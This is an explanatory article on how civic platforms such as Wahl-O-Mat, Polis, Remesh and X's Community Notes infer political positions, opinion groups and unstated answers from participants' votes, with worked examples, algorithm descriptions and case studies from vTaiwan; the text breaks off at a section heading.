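# Inferring political positions and opinion groups from answers on civic platforms

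## What civic platforms record and what can be inferred from it

A civic platform is an online tool that collects many people's views on public questions. Voters use some of these tools to compare parties before an election. Governments and political movements use others to find out what a few thousand people think of a proposed law, and the social network X uses one to choose which corrections appear under its users' posts. All of them record many small responses, such as agree or disagree, each linked to one person and one item. From these responses, software can estimate where a person stands politically, which other participants they resemble, and how they would answer a question they have not yet seen.

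### What participants do

The most widely used platforms are voting advice applications, questionnaires that compare a voter's answers with those of parties or candidates and rank the closest matches. A typical item is "The state should provide stronger financial support to the unemployed". *Voting Advice Applications* (Garzia, Marschall and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the 1980s and cites a September 2025 census that found at least one in more than 80 countries. The Dutch StemWijzer had 6,500 users in its first online edition, in 1998, and over nine million in 2023.

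Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, run by the Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb), has the largest audience. Users answer 38 statements with agree, disagree, neutral or skip (bpb, *Wie funktioniert der Wahl-O-Mat?*), and the site computes their degree of agreement with the parties they select, based on answers the parties supply. *Estimating the Recommendation Certainty in Candidate-Based Voting Advice Applications* (Bachmann, van der Weijden and colleagues, 2026) puts its use in 2025 at almost 26 million. For a single state election, bpb's *Wahl-O-Mat zur Landtagswahl in Sachsen-Anhalt erreicht 1 Million Nutzungen* (2026) announced the millionth use two days before the vote. These are counts of uses, so a voter who answers the statements three times may well be counted three times. Survey figures avoid that problem, and by that measure Norway has the highest use, with over 60 percent of voters consulting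 such a tool before the 2021 election.

The Swiss platform Smartvote matches voters with individual candidates, who fill in the questionnaire beforehand. Around one voter in five used it in the 2023 federal elections, and around 85 percent of candidates had a profile there, according to Smartvote's *Frequently asked questions*. The full questionnaire that year had 75 questions. Bachmann and colleagues report that about 76 percent of users submit it incomplete and that 34 percent answer fewer than 30 questions.

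Voters on Smartvote and Wahl-O-Mat answer questions that were fixed in advance. On Polis, open-source software that dates from 2012, participants write many of the statements themselves. A participant sees one short statement at a time, votes agree, disagree or pass, and may add a statement of up to 140 characters for others to vote on. The organiser, who sets up the consultation, writes the first statements and decides which new ones appear. Participants can stop whenever they like, and *Polis*, a description by The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind the software, emphasises that people contribute something even if they don't finish the survey. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues, 2024) classes Polis with Remesh, Make.org and All Our Ideas as "collective dialogue systems", which fall somewhere between a survey and a focus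 group.

Anyone can host Polis, so nobody has a full count of its use. The Computational Democracy Project's *Featured Case Studies* lists more than 200,000 participants for vTaiwan, a consultation process that grew out of Taiwan's 2014 protests, and 33,547 for a single conversation that the German movement Aufstehen held in 2018. Both are unusually large. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed 119 conversations with extensive data and found a median of 332 participants, 128 statements and 32.5 votes per participant.

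Other platforms collect comparisons between proposals. *Understanding Political Divisiveness using Online Participation data* (Navarrete, Macedo and colleagues, 2022) describes two sites that a research team built for the 2022 presidential elections in France and Brazil. Visitors could assemble a government programme from the candidates' proposals (120 in France, 67 in Brazil) without seeing which candidate had made which. French participants approved or rejected proposals and then ranked the ones they had approved, and the researchers converted the results into pairwise preferences. Brazilian participants gave approvals and also chose directly between two proposals. A ranking of ten proposals implies 45 pairwise preferences, and fewer than 2,000 people in France produced over a million.

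Community Notes, on X, looks least like an opinion poll. Contributors write notes that correct or add context to posts, and other contributors rate each note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone when raters who usually disagree both find it helpful. To join, a person needs six months of activity on X, a verified phone number and a clean record, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026). *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) reports that 1.15 million contributors had given 135 million ratings to 1.88 million notes by March 2025. Indicator (2025) found 26 percent fewer notes in the first ten months of 2025 than in the same months of 2024. AI accounts wrote 7.4 percent of notes between September 2025 and March 2026, according to the R Street Institute's *AI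 Writers on Community Notes*, but people still do the rating.

### The answer matrix

The data from all these activities fit into an answer matrix, a table with one row per participant and one column per statement. Each cell holds agree, disagree, pass or nothing. For Community Notes, each column is a note, and for the comparison sites, each column is a pair of proposals. Here is an invented example for a town that is consulting its residents about traffic.

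| | 1. Close the centre to private cars | 2. Raise parking charges | 3. Build the bypass | 4. Cut the tax on petrol | 5. Run buses until midnight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | agree | agree | disagree | disagree | agree |
| Ben | agree | agree | disagree | (blank) | agree |
| Chloe | agree | pass | disagree | disagree | disagree |
| David | disagree | disagree | agree | agree | agree |
| Eva | disagree | disagree | agree | agree | disagree |
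| Farid | disagree | agree | agree | (blank) | agree |

Chloe's pass on parking means she saw the statement and declined to take a side, whereas the blanks for Ben and Farid on petrol mean they either left before that statement came up or skipped it.

Such a table can be used to infer a person's political position, meaning their estimated place on one or more scales such as left to right. In this example, the scale runs from favouring cars to restricting them. Each answer that would restrict cars (agreeing with statements 1 and 2, disagreeing with 3 and 4) scores +1, each answer that would favour them scores −1, and a pass scores 0. A person's position is their average score over the statements they answered, excluding statement 5. Ana and Ben come out at +1, Chloe at +0.75, Farid at about −0.33, and David and Eva at −1. Ana's score is based on four answers and Ben's on three, but the scores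 alone don't show this. Here a person chose the scale and decided which statements belonged to it. Statistical models can instead derive the dimensions from the pattern of answers, as Bachmann and colleagues do with the answers of Swiss candidates. Smartvote publishes a map of candidates with two axes, left to right and liberal to conservative, and computes their positions from the questionnaire.

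Answers can also be used to infer membership of an opinion group, a set of participants whom an algorithm groups because they answered alike. Ana and Ben gave the same answer to all four statements they both answered. David and Eva match on four out of five. Farid matches David on three of four, Eva on two, Ana and Ben on two each, and Chloe on none. A sensible division is therefore Ana, Ben and Chloe in one group and David, Eva and Farid in the other, but Farid's place is much less secure than David's, which a list of group members would not show. Support for the late buses in statement 5 does not follow this division, since two of the three people in each group want them.

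The last inference predicts a missing answer. Ben gave no opinion on the petrol tax cut. Ana and Chloe, the only others who answered as Ben did on the town centre and the bypass, both opposed the cut, so the best guess is that Ben opposes it too. The guess for Farid is less certain, because Farid's answers on the centre and the bypass suggest support for the cut, while the answer on parking suggests opposition.

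Real matrices have far more blanks than this. Going by the medians Gelauff reports, a Polis participant votes on about a quarter of the statements. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti dropped rarely rated notes and occasional raters from their Community Notes data, which left 821,250 contributors and 1.45 million notes. The 133 million ratings that remained fill roughly one cell in 9,000. Any method for such data has to handle people who have responded to hardly any of the same items.

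### Why a few answers carry so much

All three inferences depend on correlation, the tendency of answers to different questions to go together. It is usually measured by a coefficient that runs from −1, where two sets of answers are exact opposites, through 0, where they have no linear relationship, to +1, where they rise and fall in step. With agree scored as 1, pass as 0 and disagree as −1, statements 1 and 3 in the toy table have a correlation of −1, because everybody who wants to close the centre opposes the bypass and everybody else supports it. Once a person has answered one of them, the other adds no information. Statements 1 and 2 have a correlation of about 0.56. Statements 1 and 5 have a correlation of zero, so knowing a person's view on closing the centre does not help to predict their view on buses.

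Many political opinions are correlated, though imperfectly. In the Brazilian experiment, expanding privatisation won 74.9 percent of its comparisons among participants who placed themselves on the right and 12 percent among those on the left. In France, restoring border control by leaving the Schengen agreements won 65.2 percent on the right and 26.9 percent on the left. Someone who knows a participant's answers to a few such proposals has a fair idea of whether the participant is on the left or right, and therefore of their other answers. Other divisions, such as gender, matter less. Navarrete and colleagues measured how much the scores for all the proposals differed between two groups of French participants, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 100 percent (no match at all). The difference was 69.6 percent between left and right and 27.6 percent between women and men. The participants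 were volunteers, mostly male, highly educated and more often on the left, so these figures may not hold for French voters at large.

Correlations between answers can also reveal political positions that no question asked about. Raters on Community Notes judge whether notes are helpful and are not asked how they vote. X's algorithm uses only their ratings to place notes and raters on a single scale, which in the United States is close to a left-right scale. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 95.0 percent of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fell on one side of zero and 94.6 percent of notes on posts by Democratic members fell on the other.

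Gelauff used the same principle to predict individual answers. Polis records participants as agreeing with the statements they submit, without a vote. For each submitted statement, Gelauff combined the participant's votes on earlier statements according to how each of those statements correlated with the new one among at least ten people who had voted on both. About half of the 14,105 submitted statements allowed a prediction, and 18.5 percent of those predictions were that the participant disagreed with their own statement. Some participants may have submitted claims they opposed to see how others would vote, or the correlations may have been misleading. The vote record cannot settle which, so a predicted answer does not establish what a participant thinks.

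### Publics, persons and who holds the record

The same matrix supports statements about the residents as a group and about each person. It shows that half of the six residents want the bypass, that opinion on cars falls into two camps, and that a majority in each camp supports late buses. All of this would stay true if the names in the left-hand column were shuffled. The matrix also suggests that Ben probably opposes a cut in petrol tax, which is a statement that profiles him. A political profile, in this sense, is a record tied to an identifiable person that states or implies that person's political opinions, and it can include inferred answers that the person never gave.

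Organisers mostly want a description of the opinion groups. Gelauff observes that facilitators, journalists and researchers all lead with the number of groups in a Polis conversation, and that the result is "routinely narrated as a finding about a public", though strictly it is a finding about the people who took part. But to form groups, the software has to assign each participant to one. The standard Polis export contains the vote matrix, with a row for each participant and their assigned group, but no names. Whether a row amounts to a profile therefore depends a good deal on who holds it and what else they know.

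Wahl-O-Mat uses participants' answers only to compute and display the result and does not store them, according to bpb's *Nutzungsrekord beim Wahl-O-Mat* (2021), so a record remains only if the participant kept the result. Smartvote does store answers. According to its privacy statement, *Datenschutzerklärung (DSE)* (2026), some of the data it keeps is specially protected, an outside company in Germany hosts its servers, and it may link a user's data across visits by user name, e-mail address or device identifier. Smartvote also promises there to analyse and publish answers only in anonymised and aggregated form. Third parties can still obtain individual voters' answers. Bachmann and colleagues, for example, obtained answers from the 2023 election for their research and drew from them a sample of 1,122 people, balanced by gender, age and political position.

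The most open platforms let anyone download their records. A Polis organiser can publish a conversation's votes without names. Gelauff searched the web for such files and assembled usable data from 271 conversations with 8.6 million votes. X releases every Community Notes rating, without which Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could not have studied the system. Open records let outsiders check the results, but people with other purposes can use them too. Goldberg and colleagues, writing about online public life in general, warn that governments and other political actors already use digital platforms to track citizens and influence their behaviour.

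Some people hold that grouping participants by their answers helps them find agreement that a plain count of votes would miss. Others would go further and let software predict answers people have not given, so that those who visit briefly can count as much as those who stay longer. Opponents of both practices argue that a set of answers is a political profile and needs protection as such, whatever the platform collected it for. The disagreement depends on five questions: how accurately a few answers reveal a person's politics, whether the opinion groups exist outside the software that forms them, whether anyone can trace answers back to the people who gave them, whether a political profile makes the person it describes easier to influence or punish, and whether organisers or outsiders can steer the results.

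## The case for grouping participants by their answers

People who build and use opinion-mapping tools point out that a vote total shows how many participants agree with a statement, but not whether they come from all sides or from one. Suppose 80 residents of a town drive and 20 cycle. A list of proposals ranked by votes may put ten that suit drivers above the first that suits cyclists, and someone reading the list would not learn that the cyclists exist. A proposal that most drivers and most cyclists would accept may also rank low, because drivers slightly prefer others.

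Grouping participants by their answers lets a report show both the camps and what they have in common. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* argues that the groups help participants see where they stand and learn what people who disagree with them think. A handful of groups is also easier to take in than thousands of votes. A note in vTaiwan's *UberX 自用車載客*, the introduction to a 2015 poll on the ride-hailing company Uber, told participants that the purpose was to find the different groups and the opinions they shared, not to count heads.

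The Computational Democracy Project considers political parties a crude way to group people, because a voter who chooses a party often has to give up a position on one issue to support another. Polis forms new groups from the answers in each conversation, so participants do not have to declare an allegiance and the organiser does not have to guess the opposing sides from age or income. The Project concedes that there is no single right way to find such groups, and some critics doubt that they exist outside the software.

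### How Polis forms opinion groups

The software scores each vote on a scale from +1 (agree) to −1 (disagree), and fills each blank with the average of all the votes on that statement. If 90 percent of voters agreed with a statement and 10 percent disagreed, a participant who never saw it gets +0.8. In the invented traffic consultation, the four people who answered the question on petrol tax split evenly, so Ben and Farid would each get 0.

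At this stage, the software excludes anyone who has voted on fewer than seven statements, because people with so few votes would otherwise pile up in the middle of the map, whatever they think. The Computational Democracy Project calls this threshold somewhat arbitrary. Close to 2,000 people took part in vTaiwan's Uber conversation, and 1,238 remained after the organisers removed unsuitable statements and the software applied the threshold.

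Each remaining row of the answer matrix is a point in a space with one dimension per statement, or 98 dimensions for Uber. People cannot visualize that many dimensions, so Polis reduces them to two by principal component analysis. This technique finds the straight line along which the points are most spread out, then a second line, at right angles to the first, that captures as much of the remaining spread as possible. A participant's positions along the two lines become coordinates on a flat map. Statements that split people in the same way influence the first line most, so in the traffic consultation it would run roughly from closing the centre to building the bypass, even though nobody chose that scale. In the Uber conversation, the first line separated supporters of Uber from opponents and accounted for 22 percent of the variation in the votes. The second had more to do with regulation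 and accounted for 6.2 percent, so the map left out most of the variation.

Principal component analysis measures votes from the average, so a blank filled with the average adds nothing to a person's distance from the centre. Someone with strong views and few votes would look like a moderate. To correct this, Polis multiplies each person's distance from the centre by √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number that person voted on. For a typical participant, who votes on about a quarter of the statements, the factor is about 2. The developers chose the square root because the plain ratio pushed people too far out after their first few votes. They describe the correction as somewhat ad hoc, partly because Polis tends to show the most revealing statements early. In 2021 they reported a bug that weakened the correction in heavily moderated conversations.

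Polis finds groups on the map using k-means, one of the oldest and simplest clustering methods. The algorithm starts with a chosen number of groups, k, and places k centres among the points. It assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. Polis does this twice. The first pass makes up to 100 small clusters, mainly to reduce the data sent to participants' screens whenever a new vote arrives. The second pass combines those clusters into larger groups, with separate runs for two, three, four and five groups.

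The software chooses between these runs by their silhouette score. A point's silhouette is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, where a is its average distance to the other members of its own group and b is its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. If a is 1 and b is 4, the silhouette is 0.75, which means the point is well inside its group. A value near 0 means it is on the border between two groups. Polis picks the number of groups with the highest average silhouette. Because that number can change often as votes come in, the map changes only after a new number has scored best four times in a row. Gelauff found that 85 of 114 conversations ended with two groups, the smallest number the procedure can select.

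### Which statements describe a group, and which unite them

A cluster of dots tells participants little until they know what its members think. Polis therefore looks for representative statements, those on which a group votes differently from everyone else. For each group and statement it estimates the probability that a member agrees:

P = (1 + number who agreed) / (2 + number who voted)

The added 1 and 2 smooth the estimate. Without any votes P is ½, and a single vote moves it only to ⅔ or ⅓, so a statement with only two votes, both in favour, does not count as having unanimous support. Polis divides P for the group by P for all other participants. In the traffic consultation, all three members of the group that favours cars want the bypass, which gives P = 4/5, and none of the other three do, which gives P = 1/5, so the ratio is 4. For late buses P is 3/5 in both groups and the ratio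 is 1, so that statement does not help to describe either group. Polis also multiplies the ratio by a measure of statistical confidence, since a ratio of 4 is stronger evidence with 300 voters than with three. It makes the same calculation for disagreement, but uses the result only if a group has no statement that it distinctively supports.

The same estimates give a score for agreement across groups, called group-informed consensus. Polis multiplies the values of P for all the groups:

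Group-informed consensus = P(group 1) × P(group 2) × … × P(last group)

The score is a product, so one low value lowers the whole score. Suppose 100 participants, in groups of 80 and 20, all vote on two statements.

| | Agree in group of 80 | Agree in group of 20 | Overall support | Smoothed shares | Group-informed consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 70 | 2 | 72% | 71/82 = 0.87 and 3/22 = 0.14 | 0.12 |
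| Statement B | 48 | 13 | 61% | 49/82 = 0.60 and 14/22 = 0.64 | 0.38 |

Statement A wins a plain vote by eleven points, but statement B has majority support in both groups and scores three times as high on group-informed consensus. According to the Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, this measure should counter the "tyranny of the majority", and even one small group united against a statement can keep the statement's score low. If all 20 members of the smaller group had opposed statement A, its score could not have exceeded 0.045, even if all of the other 80 participants had supported it.

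A critic may well call that a veto. An extra supporter raises the smaller group's share by 1/22 but the larger group's by only 1/82, so a vote can count for much more simply because of the group the software has put the voter in. The defence is that the score doesn't decide anything. Polis uses it to sort statements in a report, and organisers take the highest ones into a discussion, where a statement that one side detests would be a poor starting point. A statement with 75 percent support in every group scores 0.56 if there are two groups and 0.24 if there are five, so scores should be compared only within one conversation. The Project also warns that the result can vary a lot with the choice of groups.

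### Bridging without groups

Ranking by agreement across opposed groups instead of by total votes is known as bridging. Community Notes uses the same idea without dividing people into groups. Its first version, a 2021 pilot called Birdwatch on what was then Twitter, simply required that 84 percent of a note's ratings be "helpful". A large body of like-minded raters could meet that requirement alone. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the replacement, which predicts each rating as a sum:

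predicted rating = overall mean + rater term + note term + (rater position × note position)

An actual rating is 1 for helpful and 0 for not helpful. The overall mean reflects how readily people rate notes as helpful in general, and the rater term reflects how generous or harsh the rater is. Positions lie on a single axis. The product of the rater's and the note's positions raises the prediction when both are on the same side of zero and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The note term is the remaining helpfulness, which neither a generous rater nor a shared viewpoint explains. X shows a note if its note term is high enough, and in the published version the threshold was 0.40.

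The algorithm estimates these quantities by finding the values that bring its predictions closest to the actual ratings, with a penalty on large values so that a few ratings don't affect the estimates too much. The penalty is five times heavier on the overall mean, the rater terms and the note terms than on the positions (0.15 against 0.03). As a result, the algorithm explains the ratings by viewpoint as far as it can, and a note gets a high note term only if people at different points on the axis find it helpful.

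In an invented example that ignores the penalties, the overall mean is 0.3, every rater term is 0, and raters sit at either +1 or −1. Nine raters at +1 find a note helpful and one at −1 does not, so the note has 90 percent approval. A note position of 0.5 accounts for the whole difference between the two sides, which leaves a note term of only 0.2 (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for the nine, and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for the one). A second note gets four helpful ratings out of five at each end. Its approval is 80 percent on both sides, so viewpoint explains none of it and the note term is 0.5. X would show the second note and hold back the first, despite the first note's higher approval.

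Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, describe the note term as an average of the ratings after subtracting the other three parts. They note that the direction of the axis is arbitrary, since reversing every sign leaves all the products unchanged. The calculation alone therefore doesn't show which end is left and which is right. They also object that the average counts all raters equally, even those whose ratings have little to do with quality. Their version gives more weight to raters whose judgments track those of others once viewpoint is removed. On notes with many ratings, it matched the standard model's accuracy with 26 to 40 percent fewer ratings. YouTube, TikTok and Meta have started programmes modelled on Community Notes.

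Community Notes has better experimental evidence behind it than Polis does. Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, showed misleading posts to random samples of its users, with or without a note. In December 2021, people who saw notes selected by the new algorithm were 41 percent less likely to agree with the post's claim than people who saw no note. For notes selected by the 84 percent rule, the reduction was 22 percent. Democrats found the algorithm's notes about three percentage points more helpful than the alternatives, and Republicans found them about ten points more helpful, as a bridging method should achieve. But the team also used this survey to choose the algorithm, so its advantage may be partly due to chance. A new survey in April 2022, with 15,935 respondents and 46 new notes, found a smaller reduction of 26 percent and did not test the 84 percent rule. The notes also did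 not significantly change people's answers when they were asked whether the post was accurate. The researchers suspect that some people accept a correction but still feel that the post expresses a larger truth. In a later experiment during ordinary use of Twitter, people who saw notes were 25 to 34 percent less likely to like or retweet the posts.

Requiring agreement across the axis also has a drawback. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, followed 437,396 notes and found that X displayed only 10 percent of them. Of those, 30.2 percent later lost that status and disappeared. Ratings surge once a note appears under a post. People whose past ratings resemble those of the note's author tend to rate it up, while people with opposite records tend to rate it down, and the note can lose the consensus that got it displayed. Some of these ratings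 may be coordinated, but ordinary partisanship would have the same effect.

### Measuring what divides people

A ranking can place a statement that nobody feels strongly about next to one that half the participants love and the other half detest. The difference matters to anyone who wants to know where to negotiate. Navarrete and colleagues devised a measure of divisiveness for the proposals on their French and Brazilian election sites, and it requires neither opinion groups nor information about who the participants are.

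The calculation starts from one proposal, say a higher minimum wage, and compares it with every other proposal in turn. Each comparison splits the participants into those who preferred the higher wage and those who preferred the alternative. The researchers compute the proposal's score within each of the two camps, usually the percentage of comparisons it wins, and take the size of the difference. Divisiveness is the average of these differences over all the alternatives:

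Dᵢ = 1/(N − 1) × Σ |Sᵢ(those who prefer i to j) − Sᵢ(those who prefer j to i)|

Here N is the number of proposals, Sᵢ is the score of proposal i in the camp named in brackets, and the sum runs over every other proposal j. D is small if people's choice between the minimum wage and any one alternative is a poor predictor of how they rank the minimum wage in general. It is large if supporters rank the minimum wage near the top of all the proposals and opponents rank it near the bottom.

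In France, the most divisive proposal was to elect a constituent assembly and found a Sixth Republic, with a D of 53.6 percent. It ranked 11th of 120 by support, so a ranking by support alone would have made it look like a success. A promise not to send French soldiers to Ukraine was almost as divisive but ranked 89th by support. In Brazil, revoking the ceiling on public spending was the most divisive proposal, with a D of 70.7 percent, followed by further privatisation. Support explained less than 3 percent of the variation in divisiveness in France and about 12 percent in Brazil, so D adds information that a ranking by votes lacks. The same weak relationship appeared in surveys of sushi preferences and in judges' scores for Olympic ice dancing, where politics can hardly be the cause.

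They see divisive proposals as material for bargaining. One side may give way on something it cares little about in exchange for something it wants badly, and a list of agreements would not reveal such trades. But ranking proposals by divisiveness takes far more data than ranking them by support. In France, the ranking by support stabilized after about 40,000 pairwise preferences, and the ranking by divisiveness after about 300,000. Brazil produced only about 157,000, so chance may have had a large effect on its divisiveness ranking. Removing a single proposal also changed the divisiveness ranking much more than the ranking by support. A town that consults a few hundred residents could probably identify its most popular proposals this way, but not rank its divisive ones.

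### What consultations have achieved

The best-known example of grouping in practice is the 2015 consultation on Uber, which had angered Taiwan's taxi drivers. vTaiwan's organisers invited taxi drivers and Uber drivers, and advertised on Facebook to reach men and women from different regions. Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber* reports that the poll ran for four weeks and had 3,000 participants, while the Project's account gives nearly 2,000. The participants formed two groups, for and against Uber. MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018) describes the group against Uber as about twice as large as the other in the early days. Uber analysed the poll itself and concluded that most voters approved of its service. It also found that 81 percent of people who had used Uber agreed with a statement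 about its safety, compared with 34 percent of those who hadn't.

The two groups agreed on a good deal. According to the Computational Democracy Project, members of the anti-Uber group rejected the claim that taxi drivers have bad manners but did not dispute that taxi services could improve. The groups disagreed about whether Uber was sufficiently regulated, but both wanted liability insurance. MIT Technology Review lists seven statements with almost universal approval. One, that the government should set up a fair regulatory regime, is so general that few people could object to it. Others were specific enough for officials to act on, such as calls to register private passenger vehicles and to let drivers work for several fleets and platforms.

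These statements became the agenda for a live-streamed meeting on 27 August 2015. A transcript on archive.tw (2015) shows that academics who specialised in transport and taxi dispatch took part. Audrey Tang, who helped to run the process and later became digital minister, recalled in an interview on archive.tw that the organisers put the points of consensus to each party in turn. Uber agreed to give the government its insurance terms. A taxi fleet offered to introduce a new class of taxi if the transport ministry relaxed the rules on pricing, and the minister agreed. In another conversation on archive.tw, Tang credited the consultation with creating "e-taxis", which may charge more when demand is high.

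The agreement did not end the dispute with Uber. Tang acknowledged in an interview on archive.tw that UberX had not yet kept the promises on tax, registration and insurance. In December 2016, according to Taipei Times (2016), the ministry was still demanding that Uber accept regulation and pay for tax and insurance. When the ministry tightened the rules for rental cars in 2019, it did not repeat the 2015 process. Uber complained in *Service Continues* that the ministry had left out drivers, consumers and the company itself, and a commentary in Taipei Times (2019) argued that the resulting "Uber clause" put the interests of business above those of consumers. The 2015 consultation thus produced specific terms and probably a new kind of taxi licence, but it couldn't make a company comply or bind the ministry to consult in the same way again.

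Other cases show the same dependence on those in power. In March 2016 about 450 people used vTaiwan to discuss online alcohol sales, on which merchants and social groups had been deadlocked for years. They settled on sales through a few approved platforms, with payment by credit card and collection at convenience stores, which would make it hard for children to buy alcohol. By late April the government had a draft bill, but a new administration then took office and withdrew all pending bills, and this one never became law. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, nevertheless lists resolving the dispute among vTaiwan's achievements, along with a company law that parliament did pass. Bertelsmann Stiftung notes that the government can refuse to discuss an issue on vTaiwan, and that the process favours educated people who are comfortable with technology.

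Claims about vTaiwan's overall record need some caution. In August 2018 its website reported that 80 percent of its 26 cases had led to "decisive government action", which could mean much less than a law. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (Yang and Bachmann, 2025) credits vTaiwan with contributing to 26 pieces of legislation, but that number appears to be the website's count of cases. Much of the evidence also comes from people who took part in the work. Tang co-wrote *vTaiwan* (Hsiao, Lin and colleagues), a study that uses the Uber consultation as its main example.

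On Join, a larger platform that the Taiwanese government runs itself, people also moved away from the question that divided them. More than 10,000 people voted on a proposal to punish drunk driving, sexual assault and child abuse by caning. MIT Technology Review reports that they first formed three camps: those for caning, those against it, and those who thought it too light. They eventually united behind statements about preventing the crimes, for instance with alcohol locks in cars, which a yes-or-no petition on caning would not have included.

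vTaiwan's later work on artificial intelligence shows how much the result depends on the question. In 2023 it joined the British think tank Chatham House and the AI Objectives Institute in a pilot for OpenAI, which, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, gave ten teams $100,000 each. Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Recursive Public*, report that about a thousand people took part. When an international group discussed priorities for governing AI, 307 of its 389 statements won at least 70 percent agreement. A youth group that discussed regional and cultural differences reached that level on two of 51. In Taiwan, where participants considered what AI should do when human rights conflict with local law or culture, the figure was 43 of 75. The researchers conclude that broad agreement may break down once people face narrower decisions.

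High agreement is normal on Polis. Gelauff found that 81.7 percent of statements with at least ten votes from people other than their author drew more agreement than disagreement. If the 70 percent in the OpenAI pilot is a share of all votes, it has the weakness that grouping is meant to fix, because a small group can be almost entirely opposed even when overall agreement is 70 percent. The international participants were volunteers, about half of whom lived in the United Kingdom and about half of whom worked in or around AI. OpenAI received the results but had no obligation to act on them.

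In December 2024 vTaiwan used Polis again, to gather opinions for a proposed basic law on AI. Yang and Bachmann report that 104 people voted online and fell into five opinion groups. Organisers then used the five statements that had divided them most as the agenda for a workshop, where 44 people voted on each statement before and after discussing it. On whether governments should prevent AI from reinforcing stereotypes, the average moved from −0.17 to 0.69 on a scale from −2 to 2. On whether AI companies should disclose their algorithms and data, more than half of the participants changed their answer. Their views ended up closer together, but the average moved slightly towards disagreement. Nobody knows how a similar group would have moved without the discussion, or with statements chosen in some other way.

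Yang and Bachmann also studied another use of grouping in the Swiss city of Winterthur, where 35 randomly invited residents met to distribute money for culture. An algorithm placed them on a two-dimensional map according to their earlier votes and cut the map into six slices. People first discussed the projects with others in their own slice and then in mixed groups. The like-minded round was meant to let minority interests develop before they competed with popular ones, and it seems to have worked. Of the 17 projects chosen through discussion, seven owed their place mainly to that round and three mainly to the mixed one. In the like-minded round, 83 percent found it easy to reach a decision, compared with 65 percent in the mixed round. However, everyone did the like-minded round first, so tiredness or the order of the discussions may explain part of the difference.

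The case for Polis rests mainly on the claim that people look for common ground once they can see the groups. Tang says the map of opinions and the lack of a reply button stop people from wasting time on divisive statements. The Computational Democracy Project called this a hypothesis in 2021 and acknowledged that no study had compared how people behave with and without the map. A later randomised trial by Venkat (2024), cited by Gelauff, did at least test the summaries that Polis produces. It showed a nationally representative sample a Polis summary or summaries from other algorithms. Participants felt better represented by a summary from computational social choice, the mathematical study of voting rules, than by the Polis summary.

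## The case for predicting answers people have not given

A consultation soon contains more statements than anyone will read. Participants in the Polis conversations that Gelauff analysed had access to less than half of the statements, and voted on fewer still. César Hidalgo suggested in a 2018 talk that software could do part of the work for them. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) argue in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* that voting for a party's bundle of policies saves people from judging each one, and that a personal software agent could save them the same effort while still treating each policy separately.

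Predicted answers have three uses. An organiser can fill in answers that participants did not give, so that the tallies depend less on who happened to vote on what. A researcher can predict answers for people who did not take part, so that a small sample better represents a larger population. A citizen can let software answer on their behalf and have those answers count. A method that is good enough for one of these uses may be useless for another.

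### Filling gaps in a tally

Suppose 100 residents join the traffic consultation, 50 who cycle and 50 who drive. A late statement proposes turning a car park into a square. Forty cyclists vote on it and 36 agree, but only ten drivers get that far and two of them agree. The tally is 38 out of 50 in favour, or 76 percent. If the missing residents think like the rest of their group, support among all 100 is 55 percent. Goldberg and colleagues describe this kind of imbalance as a reason to predict missing votes. The correction depends on the assumption that drivers who left early have the same views as drivers who stayed.

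Remesh, a platform on which participants answer a moderator's questions and vote on one another's replies, already predicts the votes that participants have not cast. A typical session takes an hour and includes about 30 rounds of replies and votes, according to *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023), so each participant can judge only a fraction of the replies. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) explains that the software fills in the missing votes, then calculates the share of people who agree from the actual and predicted votes together. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, put the accuracy of the predictions at 75 to 80 percent.

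Accurate predictions of individual answers can still add up to a wrong total. Suppose 60 of 100 residents want late buses and there is no way to tell which 60. The best guess for each resident is "agree". That guess is right 60 percent of the time, but counting the guesses puts support at 100 percent instead of 60. Adding up probabilities instead of yes-or-no guesses would avoid this, provided that people agree about 60 percent of the time when the software gives a probability of 60 percent.

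Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, tested how serious the problem is. They took 14 consultations from Polis, Remesh and the French platform Make.org, including vTaiwan's on Uber, hid some of the votes and had several kinds of software predict them, some from the pattern of votes alone and others also from the wording of the statements. For each statement, the researchers then computed a 95 percent confidence interval from the real votes and checked whether the completed tally fell inside it. No method achieved this for more than 95 percent of the statements in any consultation. Accuracy on individual votes explained only about 5 percent of the variation in this measure.

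A weakness of this test is that it treats the real votes as a random sample. Often they aren't, which is the reason for filling gaps. In the car park example, the interval around 76 percent runs from about 63 to 86 percent, so software that correctly estimated 55 percent would fail the test. But Remesh picks at random which replies each participant judges, so its tallies should need little correction, and the methods still failed the test there.

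Lequeu and colleagues also looked at demographic groups in three consultations. For each statement, they found the group whose approval rate the predictions distorted most. With the best method, that group's predicted approval rate was off by 21.7 percentage points on average. Some of that error may be chance, since they could check predictions only against the hidden votes, and a small group has few of those. Giving the software more votes per participant reduced the distortion within groups but did little to make the overall tallies more plausible. They also tried a 2025 language model, Qwen3-8B, but only on these three consultations, because the largest consultation would have required 250 million predictions. No method was clearly best on every measure.

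### The Brazilian experiment

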